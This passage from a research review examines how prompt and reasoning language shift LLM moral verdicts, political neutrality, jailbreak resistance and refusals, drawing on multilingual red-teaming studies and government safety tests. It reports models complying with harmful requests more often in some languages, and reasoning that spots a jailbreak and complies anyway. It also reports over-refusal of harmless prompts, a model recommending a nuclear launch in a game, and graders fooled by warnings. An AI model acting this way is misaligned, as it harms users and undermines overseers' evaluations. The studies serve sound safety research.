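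Some of those reasons do seem to reflect different values. In one Reddit post, a woman told her parents that her brother had a secret daughter. A model working entirely in English blamed her for violating her brother's privacy, but in Chinese it excused her because she acted out of concern for truth and responsibility in the family. In another post, a couple asked relatives who were staying with them not to shower together. The verdict in English was that the request needlessly restricted guests under great stress, while the verdict in Chinese was that the homeowners had the right to set rules. Li and colleagues picked these cases because the verdict flipped and the moral concerns shifted a lot, so the cases show that such changes happen but not how often. The language of the question and the language of the reasoning changed together in these examples, so the reasoning language may not be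 responsible.

Li and colleagues expect a shift in severity to be easier to correct than a change in values. Adjusting a model's threshold for guilt might remove the average leniency, but about a third of the flips between English and Chinese reasoning went toward guilt, and raising or lowering the threshold cannot fix errors in both directions.

### What else the instruction changed

Models do not always reason in the language they are told to use. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), they may fall back on their preferred language, typically English, whatever the instruction. The Ghent models almost always reasoned in Chinese about English stories when told to, but some kept reasoning in Chinese about Chinese stories when told to use English. Six models complied at least 94% of the time. DeepSeek complied 74% of the time, Grok 73%,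 and Ernie 37% on the Reddit posts and never on the Chinese dilemmas. Among the six compliant models, the effect of reasoning language was 5.17 points and that of input language 3.54, which lowers the ratio between them from about 2 to about 1.5.

When Ernie read the Chinese dilemmas in Chinese, it reasoned in Chinese even when told to think in English. Yet it found 43.6% of narrators in the wrong with that instruction and 31.5% when told to think in Chinese. If those figures are right, the reasoning language cannot explain the difference, because it did not change. The model may have responded to the persona of a native speaker, or to the language of the short explanation that came with each verdict.

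Li and colleagues tested the persona explanation on three models and 30 stories. One prompt told the model to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards it would use in English. Compared with the ordinary Chinese prompt, this lowered the flip rate from 50.0% to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. The reductions for Qwen and Claude amount to about one story each. The persona may account for some of the effect, but the test is too small to show how much. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* also describes a cleaner method, which is to begin the reasoning in the desired language and let the model continue. That could set the language without suggesting a nationality.

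The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long, counted in characters. Part of this gap comes from the writing system, because Mandarin generally needs fewer characters than languages in the Latin script for the same content (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, *A Bit of a Problem*, 2024). But the models may also have deliberated less in Chinese, and lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning. Comparing only reasoning with similar amounts of content would help separate the effect of length from that of language. Li and colleagues suggest a length-matched comparison but did not run one.

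In the quarter of cases where a model's English and Chinese reasoning were most similar in meaning, 14.47% of verdicts flipped, compared with 19.34% overall. The rate fell to 2.93% when the short explanations of the verdicts were also among the most similar. That second drop is unsurprising, because an explanation of guilt will seldom resemble an explanation of innocence. The first drop is modest, which suggests that differences in the written reasoning, at least as measured here, account for only part of the flips.

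### Translation and the average

Translation cannot directly explain the effect of reasoning language, because the story's text stays the same when only the reasoning language changes. It is a bigger problem for the effect of input language, because the model that translated the Reddit posts sometimes also moved their setting to China. YouTube clips became posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform, and a text message became a WeChat link. A verdict that changed with the translation may have changed because of the new setting.

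Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment on eight models with Google Translate, and the average effects hardly changed, at 7.79 points for reasoning language and 3.35 for input language. In a separate comparison of the all-English and all-Chinese conditions, the shift toward leniency shrank from 5.6 to 2.6 points with Google's translations, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

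The repeat also shows that only a few models produce the two-to-one ratio. The reasoning language moved Ernie by 27.88 points, DeepSeek by 10.41 and Nemotron by 7.69. In each of the other five models, the effects of reasoning language and input language were within about a point of each other, so for most models the reasoning language did not clearly matter more.

### Japanese and a nuclear launch

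With only one pair of languages, the Ghent experiment cannot show whether Chinese makes models lenient or whether any language other than English would. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used the same two-by-two design with English and Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a fictional country in a strategy game. The country was about to win anyway but could also launch nuclear weapons at a rival that had none. Touchent ran each combination 30 times, and Claude chose to launch this often:

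| | English reasoning | Japanese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

According to the Ghent formulas, the reasoning language moved the launch rate by 64.5 points and the input language moved it by 21.5. Touchent's instruction specified the language of analysis but did not assign a native speaker's persona, so a persona is a less likely explanation here.

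However, telling Claude to reason in English raised launches by 53 points, even though the prompt was already in English. Without that instruction, Claude launched in 40% of the English runs. Touchent suggests that forced analysis in English made the model focus more on winning.

The direction of the effect is also hard to generalize. In the runs without a reasoning instruction, moral vocabulary appeared in 80% of Claude's Japanese reasoning and 43% of its English reasoning, although the prompt contained none. Japanese seems to have made the model more scrupulous about its own advice, whereas Chinese made the Ghent models milder toward other people. Those tasks are very different, but the direction also varied by language and model within Touchent's game. Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs with an English prompt, 13% with a Japanese one, and every run with a French or Portuguese one.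 Five of the nine models showed no effect of language, and four of those five launched almost every time in any language.

### From a single model to a debate

The judge in an AI debate has the role most like that of the Ghent models, because it reads a text, may reason in private and then gives a verdict. Someone who translates the transcript should therefore also check which language the judge reasons in, since it may well differ from the language of the transcript. *Language Matters* (2025) found that reasoning models tend to default to languages with plenty of training text, such as English, whatever the language of the question. A judge that reads a Chinese debate might therefore reason in English. Forcing it to reason in the language of the debate could make it judge less well. The same study found that forcing the reasoning language lowered performance on reasoning tasks, especially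 in languages with little training text, although it helped on questions about culture.

Whether a drift toward leniency would change the winner depends on the question. If the debaters disagree about whether someone acted wrongly, a more lenient judge favors the defense. If they disagree about which of two factual answers is correct, a judge that treats both more leniently by the same amount may still choose the same one. The flips from input language are harder to correct for because they go in both directions.

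The Ghent models judged alone, so nobody challenged their reasoning. In a debate, an opponent might expose an argument that succeeds only in one language, or might exploit the judge's weakness in that language. The debaters could also find different arguments in Chinese than in English, and their arguments have to persuade someone else, unlike a judge's private reasoning. The effect of reasoning language on a single model therefore may not predict the effect of deliberation language on a debate. Experiments that hold the same debate in Chinese and English test the effect on debate more directly.

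## Political questions asked in sixteen languages

People often want an AI system to take no side on political questions, for instance when it summarizes a debate. If the system's middle ground changed with the language, Thai and English readers could each get a summary that seemed balanced but leaned a different way. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) measured where this middle ground lies for 11 models in 16 languages. The models wrote about 74,000 passages on 14 topics, from immigration to public transport.

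### A scale made from the model's own arguments

To measure whether a text is neutral, researchers have to decide where the middle is. A fixed questionnaire builds in its authors' view of that, which may suit one country better than another. Amayuelas and colleagues instead let each model define the two ends of the scale. They took every combination of a model, a language and a topic separately and followed these steps:

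1. The model writes ten passages for a policy, ten against it, and ten on the topic with no side specified. One English prompt reads "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." For the other passages, a word such as "opposing" or "regarding" replaces "supporting."
2. An embedding model, a program that represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, converts each passage.
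3. A statistical model learns to tell the passages for the policy from those against it by giving each number a weight.
4. The same weights give each neutral passage a probability *p* of belonging to the "for" side. Its score is 2*p* − 1, so −1 is clearly against, +1 is clearly for, and 0 is halfway.
5. The average score of the ten neutral passages is the neutral point.

The researchers did this with three embedding models, then standardized and averaged the scores, so one unit on the final scale is roughly one standard deviation.

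The scale compares a model's neutral Thai text only with its own Thai arguments, so nobody has to define a centrist position or translate the passages. This also makes the neutral point relative. If a model argued against immigration more mildly in Thai than in English, the same neutral passage could get a different score in the two languages. The neutral prompts leave out the side but don't ask for balance, and one of the five formats is an editorial, which normally takes a side. The neutral point therefore shows the position a model takes when nobody gives it a side, and an explicit request for balance might produce a different result.

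Amayuelas and colleagues checked the scores against human ratings in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian. For single passages, the rank correlation between scores and ratings was only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.64 between two English raters. The correlation was higher for averages by topic, at 0.51 to 0.77, so the averages are more trustworthy than individual scores.

### Language, topic and model

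The researchers then split the variance of the scores by source:

| Source | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for the same model, language and topic | 88.0% | – |
| Language | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model | 1.4% | 12% |

Language accounts for about five times as much of the systematic variance as the choice of model does. Systematic variance excludes differences between prompts within one combination of model, language and topic. The models also show similar patterns across languages and topics. Each model's pattern had an average correlation of 0.61 with the mean of the other ten, and the estimated correlation without sampling noise is about 0.9. Switching to another company's model would therefore not remove most of the language differences.

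The 62% includes differences between languages that appear only on particular topics. A lean that a language shows on every topic accounts for just 8% of the systematic variance.

### Wording within one language

The 88% matters as much as the 62%. For the same model and topic, changing the prompt within a language usually moved the score much more than changing the language. The standard deviation between prompts was about 3.4 times the standard deviation between languages. If someone asks for one summary in Thai and one in English and the two lean differently, that is very weak evidence that the language caused the difference.

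Randomness in the models' writing explains hardly any of this. When Amayuelas and colleagues had five models rewrite the neutral passages with random word choice turned off, the share fell only from 87.3% to 86.8%.

However, differences in wording do not account for all of the 88%. The ten prompts also asked for different things, such as a news article about cutting emissions or a report about the economy. Some of the variation must also come from the scoring, which is imprecise for single passages. At most 45% of the variation between prompts comes from the models reacting to a given prompt in the same way, and so can be traced to the prompts themselves.

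A narrower comparison, using only the neutral prompts, comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. These prompts used five near-synonyms, such as "about," "regarding" and "concerning." After a correction for noise, swapping one for another moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, changing the language moved it by 0.28, and changing the model moved it by 0.09. Language therefore had a larger effect than a trivial rewording, but less than twice as large.

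### Why one correction per language fails

If Chinese texts always leaned a little toward "for," a developer could measure the lean and subtract it. Portuguese and Chinese show why this would not work. These are their neutral points, averaged over the 11 models and measured from the average of all 16 languages on each topic:

| | Portuguese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Public transport | −0.42 | +0.81 |
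| Education | +0.01 | +0.54 |
| Immigration | +0.24 | −0.32 |
| Military | +0.11 | −0.45 |
| Average of all 14 topics | +0.03 | +0.14 |

On average, Chinese results are 0.11 units further toward "for." Subtracting 0.11 would barely reduce the 1.23-unit gap on public transport and would widen the gap on immigration. A correction would need a separate value for each language on each topic. It is also hard to guess which topics need correcting. Amayuelas and colleagues expected value-laden topics to vary more by language than technical ones, but found no significant difference.

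Thai and Swahili come closest to a fixed lean, with neutral points further toward "against" than average on 12 of the 14 topics.

The published results show little sign that any language leans steadily to the left or right. A language's average could hide such a lean, because the left tends to support gender policies but oppose a stronger emphasis on national identity, and the two would cancel out. But if gender, immigration, climate change and renewable energy count as left-wing causes, and nationalism, the military, crime and religion as right-wing ones, no language leans either way by more than 0.14 units.

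### One set of translations

Claude Opus 4.7 translated the building blocks of the prompts, 1,770 short phrases, into the other 15 languages once. Each language was therefore tested with only one wording, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the wording. The similarity between models doesn't rule out a wording effect, because all 11 received the same phrases. If the Greek word for "supporting" were unusually strong, it might shift every model's answers in the same way.

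In an audit, other models gave 89% of the phrases the top score for matching the English. Two independent methods both flagged 124 phrases, and 94 of these were the words that set the side, such as "supporting" or "critical of." Errors in these words are the riskiest because they determine the ends of the scale. The near-synonym test doesn't cover this risk because it changed only the neutral words.

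Two other results make accidents of wording a more plausible explanation. First, the differences don't seem to follow culture. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the neutral points with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs, and found no significant match on any of 11 topics, although 16 languages are too few for a sensitive test. Second, related languages are hardly closer together than unrelated ones. The typical spread, recalculated from the published averages, is 0.26 units among English, German, Spanish and French and 0.27 among all 16 languages. If the differences came from the societies that speak each language, the four European languages would probably be more alike. A second, independent set of translations would help settle whether wording is the cause.

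### Rankings that reverse

Levy Yeyati and colleagues did test other translations of their political questionnaire, the Political Compass. Its 62 statements place a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers gave it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large.

When the questionnaire was in Spanish or French instead of English, four or five of the ten possible pairs among the five models reversed their order, depending on the axis. Shuffling the models at random would reverse five pairs on average, so the English ranking was almost no help in predicting the Spanish and French rankings. This is partly because the models' scores were close together. In English, the three OpenAI models were within 0.07 points of one another on an economic axis that runs from −10 to 10, and a tiny change can reorder them.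 All five models stayed on the economic left in every language.

Some shifts were far too large to be explained by near-ties. GPT-3.5 scored −5.7 on the economic axis in English and −0.9 in French, while Qwen-2.5's scores hardly changed.

The new translations, made with the program DeepL, mostly confirmed these results. The Spanish one differed from the official version in 55 of the 62 statements. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a few particular statements, 12 kept their direction and remained just as robust. About three reversals per axis also appeared with both translations of each language. Awkward phrasing in the official Spanish or French version is therefore not the main explanation.

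Paraphrasing changed the results more. Levy Yeyati and colleagues translated each version into German and back to get new wordings, and GPT-3.5's apparent shift to the right in Spanish fell from 2.1 points to about zero. Four of the five models now scored clearly further left in Spanish than in English, up from one with the original wording. The likely reason is that rewording the English questionnaire shifted four models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, while the average difference between the official Spanish and English versions was only 0.8. The paraphrased answers were collected in separate sessions, so wording may not explain the whole change, but its effect here seems at least as large as that of switching to Spanish. The French results were more stable. On another questionnaire, the models' scores again differed by language, but often in other directions.

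### Mandarin, Portuguese and state media

Language seems to have a more predictable effect when its speakers' government has a stake in the question. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, later updated with models from 2026, asked models about seven disputes between the United States and China. They presented each statement in two opposing versions. For example, one version was that an American promise to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the other was the opposite. A model that agrees with everything agrees with both versions, so its answers cancel out.

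On a scale from −2 (for China) to +2 (for the United States), all 11 models, including the American ones, moved toward China when the language changed from English to Mandarin. The average shift was 0.84 points. To check whether another language would have a similar effect, the researchers repeated the test in Portuguese, and the average shift was only 0.12. Switching from English therefore explains little of the Mandarin result. However, Portuguese is a fairly easy control because it is related to English and shares its alphabet. A more distant language unconnected to either country would have been a stricter control.

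Guey and colleagues used one translation of each statement and checked it through back-translation and human review. Mistranslation could explain the result only if the errors favored China across most of the topics, which seems unlikely.

A fixed correction would work better here than in the 16-language experiment. The average difference between the two languages accounted for 8.8% of the variation in answers, and differences specific to a topic for 2.5%. All seven disputes have the same two sides, so a lean toward one side adds up across topics instead of canceling out. There were exceptions on Taiwan, where Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were more favorable to the American position in Mandarin than in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) found differences between Chinese and English answers about Taiwan's sovereignty in 15 of 17 models. Ko is a member of Taiwan's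 parliament.

Training data is a likely cause. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that 1.6% of the Chinese documents in a large public training collection matched material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They then trained a small model further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Across 37 countries, models answering in a country's main language were also more favorable to its government where the press was less free. This cross-country result is only a correlation, but the training experiment shows that state material in training data can make a model's answers more favorable to the government.

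Guey and colleagues also found that a model's country of origin mattered about as much as the language (9.1% of the variation). In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) found that origin predicted bias on American governance and foreign policy better than language did. The five-to-one advantage of language over model in the 16-language experiment is therefore not a general rule.

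### Five languages with almost no difference

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice tools, which help citizens find the party closest to their views. Overall, answers in the other four languages were not significantly further left or right than those in English. The main exception was the environment, where answers in German, Spanish and Italian favored more protection than the English ones.

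They also trained two small models to hold more left-wing or right-wing views, using only English party manifestos. The models' answers shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages, which is good evidence that a model's political positions are largely shared between these languages. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that new training can shift answers equally in every language and leave older differences between the languages in place.

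One possible explanation for the disagreement is the choice of languages, since these five are closely connected and all have plenty of training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Political Compass scores differed among three of these five, and the neutral points of English, German, Spanish and French were nearly as far apart as those of all 16 languages.

The selection of models may also have affected the results. Weeber and colleagues began with 15 models and kept the six whose answers were reasonably stable when the prompt changed. This probably removed some models whose answers would also have changed with the language. Yet GPT-3.5 passed the test and moved more than any other model on the Political Compass. The remaining models were also mostly small. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which covered 14 languages, found significant differences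 between more pairs of languages in larger models, according to Levy Yeyati and colleagues.

Averaging probably explains more. Weeber and colleagues averaged over many phrasings and samples, which removes much of the noise from wording. Their overall score also combines statements on many issues, so a shift to the left on one can cancel a shift to the right on another, just as opposite verdict flips cancel in a net shift. If language effects depend on the topic, the overall score should barely differ between languages while scores on single issues still do, as they did on the environment. With only 16 to 55 statements per issue, the study could easily have missed real differences on other issues. An earlier comparison, *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), used just 38 statements and found that the parties a model agreed with varied significantly between German and English.

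The task matters too, because a model writing an article can choose what to emphasize, while one that has to agree or disagree may fall back on a position it has learned. But some models' yes-or-no answers also depend heavily on the language. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked models to vote in 48 Swiss referendums, using the government's official texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages 98% of the time, while Mistral Large did so only 50% of the time. GPT-5.4 also matched the real result in 98% of the votes, so it may have been recalling results, which are the same in every language.

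The studies suggest that the language of a prompt rarely changes a model's overall politics but often changes its position on a particular issue. On most issues, the direction of the change is hard to predict, and the prompt's wording can matter as much as its language.

### Judges and summaries meant to be neutral

A debate about immigration needs a judge that is neutral about immigration in the language of that debate. The organizers would have to test the judge on that topic and in that language, with several wordings of its instructions, because a good average score in English, or even across all topics in Thai, doesn't show that it is neutral there. Asking the question in both directions, as Guey and colleagues did, would show whether the judge tends to agree with any statement it is given, but it would not remove a bias that comes from the language.

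Asking for a summary in several ways and comparing the results would reduce the risk that one prompt's wording skews it. If the audience speaks two languages, the organizers could also write one summary and translate it. Separate summaries might lean in different directions, while a translated one should carry the same lean to both groups, apart from translation errors. The debaters could check that summary for fairness before anyone else reads it. None of these experiments tested whether a shift of the size they measured would change a reader's verdict.

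Models do not argue both sides of a policy equally well, so even a neutral judge may be given a stronger case for one side. Amayuelas and colleagues had an automated judge compare over 12,000 pairs of passages for and against the same policy. It found that models had helped one side more in 14.5% of all pairs, and in 25–40% of pairs on gender, immigration and climate change. The favored side was nearly always the one for the policy. Another automated judge found far fewer unequal pairs, so the rate is uncertain. But in all 16 languages, the passages against a policy contained more caveats and concessions than those for it, and models also refused to write them more often. Having the two debaters swap sides would not fix this if both argue the same side more weakly.

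## Refusals and government safety tests across languages

In the 16-language experiment, models refused to write against a policy more often than for it. In a debate, such a refusal can decide the outcome because the judge then reads only one side. Carro and colleagues found that people judged more accurately after reading a debate but not after reading a single adviser, so a missing side could remove most of the debate's value. Suppose two copies of a model debate in Punjabi whether the state should fund religious schools, and the copy arguing against funding declines because the topic is sensitive. If the same model argues both sides in English, the two debates may end differently even though both judges read carefully.

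Companies rightly train models to decline requests for help with crimes or weapons, but a trained model can still answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Refusing harmless requests is the failure that would leave most debates one-sided, but researchers have studied harmful answers far more. Their tests also use single requests instead of debates, so any conclusion about debates is an inference.

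### From MultiJail to its re-run

In 2023, Deng, Zhang and colleagues published MultiJail, a collection of harmful requests in several languages. Models gave unsafe answers considerably more often when the requests were in low-resource languages, and other researchers found the same with other prompts. The usual explanation was that models had learned to refuse from mostly English examples.

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, repeated the test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. They collected 81,900 responses in ten languages, or 630 from each model in each language. On average, the models answered unsafely 24.5% of the time in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Javanese and Swahili) and 22.2% of the time in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese). The gap varied widely between models:

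| Model | Unsafe answers in low-resource languages, compared with high-resource ones |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4, Qwen 3 | 0.1 to 1.5 points fewer |
| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, o4-mini | 0.2 to 0.5 points fewer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no difference |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7 points more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 points more |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.8 points more |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 9.4 points more |
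| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4 points more |

The last three models account for the whole average gap. Lee and colleagues write that the gap stayed within one percentage point for all the frontier models (the most capable ones) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their figures support this for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Gemini 3 Pro's gap was 2.8 points. Having open weights doesn't explain the pattern, since the four models in the top row have them too.

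A model can still be unsafe after the safety gap between languages closes. More than a fifth of the answers were unsafe even in the high-resource languages. Poor language skills can also make a model look safer than it is, because a garbled answer is little help to a criminal.

Other tests of small models still find large gaps. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmful and harmless requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones.

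Gemma 2 9B was tested in both experiments, with a gap of less than a point in one and 24 points in the other. The choice of languages probably explains much of this difference. Swahili was the only low-resource language in both experiments, and Gemma refused 86.2% of Aziz and colleagues' harmful requests in Swahili but only 54.9% in Burmese. The same model can therefore handle two low-resource languages very differently, and a good result in Swahili is weak evidence about Burmese. The experiments also measured different things, refusals in one and unsafe answers in the other, and a model that fails to refuse may still give an answer too vague or confused to be unsafe.

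Testing a model only in English can underestimate or overestimate how often it complies with harmful requests in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open models on 200 harmful requests in English and on versions of them in up to 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 complied with none of the original English requests but with 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%), while Qwen3.5 stayed below 1% in both. The translated requests also had some details replaced, so language may not explain the whole difference.

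### More caution in Korean

The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* compared English with Korean. The researchers tested 14 models on 1,235 prompts that experts had written to get past safeguards. Many of the prompts mentioned particular agencies or places. The researchers made four versions of each of these, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (the United States or South Korea). This separates the effect of the language from that of the country a prompt is about.

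Switching the language to Korean lowered the answers' harm score by about 10 points on average on a 100-point scale, and moving the setting to Korea lowered it by about 4. Earlier research would predict the opposite.

Part of the language effect probably came from translation. The experts had refined their prompts in English by trying them on American models, and carefully chosen wording may lose its effect in Korean. Lee and colleagues therefore reduced every prompt to a plain request of one or two sentences. The average effect of Korean then nearly vanished, because closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while the five large open models complied 6.0 points more often. Korean itself seems to make only the closed models more likely to refuse.

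That caution also affected harmless requests, which some models refused up to about twice as often in Korean. For AI debate, this is more concerning than the harm scores, because a model that becomes more careful in Korean could pass a safety test in that language and still be a worse debater.

### Refusals of harmless requests

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) measured this problem in 12 South Asian languages. They wrote 500 English prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health rumors, including 125 harmless ones as a control, and native speakers translated them. Ten models answered, and GPT-4o labeled each of the 60,000 answers safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal.

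Overall, the models refused 4–9% of the harmless prompts, but Mistral 7B, an old, small model, refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi. Across all prompts, it refused 35.3% of the time but still gave an unsafe answer 45.5% of the time.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in all 12 languages. They conclude that identical prompts get different safety judgments nearly 90% of the time when the language changes. That claim needs more care, because one differing label is enough to break full agreement. If each translation independently got a prompt's usual label 85% of the time, all 12 labels would match for only 14% of prompts. The consistency scores for individual models were much higher, from 58% to 85%.

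Some of the disagreement also comes from the labels, because GPT-4o and human annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.64. The main analysis has no wording baseline either.

Newer models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions in any language tested. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 answers from each of four models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but none in English. GPT-5.4 and o4-mini refused fewer than one in a thousand overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

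But a model that agrees to answer may still answer badly. In a wider group of ten models, an automated judge scored 10.3% of English answers below 3 out of 5, compared with 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Problems with terminology and fluency were common. GPT-5.4 did equally well in high-resource and low-resource languages, so this is mostly a weakness of open models. If an open model debated in Zulu, weak arguments would probably be a bigger problem than refusals.

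Refusal rates are informative only when the test also includes harmless requests in the same language. In Yoruba, the small Qwen model that Aziz and colleagues tested refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. In Neuwinger and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-20B complied with only 0.4% of the translated harmful requests but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. The 31.8% figure is probably too high, because human raters agreed that a prompt was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

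### Harm registered but not refused

When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. Aziz and colleagues looked inside the three small models to try to find out which.

A language model represents a prompt internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and a new prompt's position along it is its harm score.

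The score still worked fairly well in languages that were not used to construct it. In most of them, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Lowering the threshold for those languages could catch more of them.

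The researchers then built a correction that needed no retraining. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language to reset the threshold and adjusted the model's internal signal to match. Refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%.

A shifted threshold can't be the whole explanation, because two-thirds of Qwen's remaining failures were requests that the correction had flagged as harmful and that the model answered anyway. In Amharic, Qwen was originally no more likely to refuse harmful requests (4.4%) than harmless ones (5.4%). Larger models may also work differently.

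Lee and colleagues found some related evidence in larger models that write out their reasoning. They examined cases in which the same model responded safely to one version of a prompt and unsafely to another. In roughly a third of these cases, the written reasoning identified the attempt to get around the safeguards, but the model complied anyway. This share is approximate because an automated analyst sorted the cases.

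If the cause is a lack of examples, training in more languages should help. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 harmful English requests into more than a million prompts in 44 languages, with harmless counterparts that kept most of the same wording. They report that models trained on this material were better at resisting harmful requests outside English and refused fewer harmless ones. The harmless counterparts matter because training on harmful requests alone could teach a model to refuse any prompt that is in an unfamiliar language or contains a sensitive word.

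### Ten languages, two models

Governments have started to run their own multilingual tests. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models that are now old, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Swahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The test was mainly meant to teach the participants how to run such tests, and the organizers call the results indicative.

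1. The organizers chose 699 English prompts from existing collections. Of these, 251 tried to get around safeguards, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.
2. The institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts, using both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked them. Some languages got only part of the set.
3. Both models answered the prompts.
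4. A third language model labeled each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether it was a refusal.
5. People who knew the language labeled the answers too, and their labels took precedence.

An answer counted as acceptable if it was safe and relevant, so the acceptability rate is not a refusal rate. The published results do not show which model is which. Model A's answers were acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and more than 80% in every language. Model B averaged 73.7%, and its lowest rate in any language was just above 60%. Rates were usually slightly higher in English, and those in other languages were within about 10–15% of the English rate.

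Results also varied by type of harm. Both models did worst on attempts to get around their safeguards, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts. In most languages, the models did best at protecting intellectual property. On privacy, both models scored lower in English than in several other languages, with a gap between English and the best language of about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B.

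Some answers were acceptable in English but not in another language, or the reverse. Human reviewers attributed over 80% of these mismatches to differences in the answers' content rather than to subjective grading. The reported results come from a single run in each language. The organizers repeated the test in English and Japanese and found the results consistent enough, but they did not reword the prompts, so some of the differences may come from wording rather than language.

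The mismatches did not always favor English. The Cantonese graders, who worked with a smaller set of prompts, found only the English answer acceptable as often as they found only the Cantonese answer acceptable.

The exercise also found that the form of refusals varied by language. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a direct "no," which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, they sometimes advised against the request or offered a lawful alternative without declining. A program that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss many of these refusals, and a debate organizer who relied on it might not notice that a debater had avoided its assigned side.

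### Where people and the automated grader disagreed

The automated grader's labels matched the human ones much better in some languages than in others:

| Language | Share of answers on which they disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

Most often, the model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning. In one privacy prompt, the user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named person would work for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test requires and recommended consulting a lawyer. The automated grader found this acceptable, but the human grader thought the detail and tone encouraged the user to go ahead.

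These disagreements are large enough to distort a comparison between languages. If the grader is too lenient in 15% of the Japanese cases and 3% of the English ones, Japanese will look 12 points safer relative to English than it is, which could hide most or all of a gap as large as the one the exercise found. The amount of text available in a language doesn't predict the level of agreement, which was worst in Japanese, despite its plentiful text, and among the best in Kiswahili, which has far less.

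Some answers were hard for anyone to grade. Asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was a certain person's biological parent, one model produced incomprehensible Telugu, then switched to English and discussed where an American actress was born. The answer revealed nothing private, but calling it safe would give the model credit for failing to process the question, so the graders added a "not applicable" label for such cases.

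### Agents in nine languages

A later exercise by the same network tested agents, models that use tools such as email or file search to complete tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The exercise added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay.

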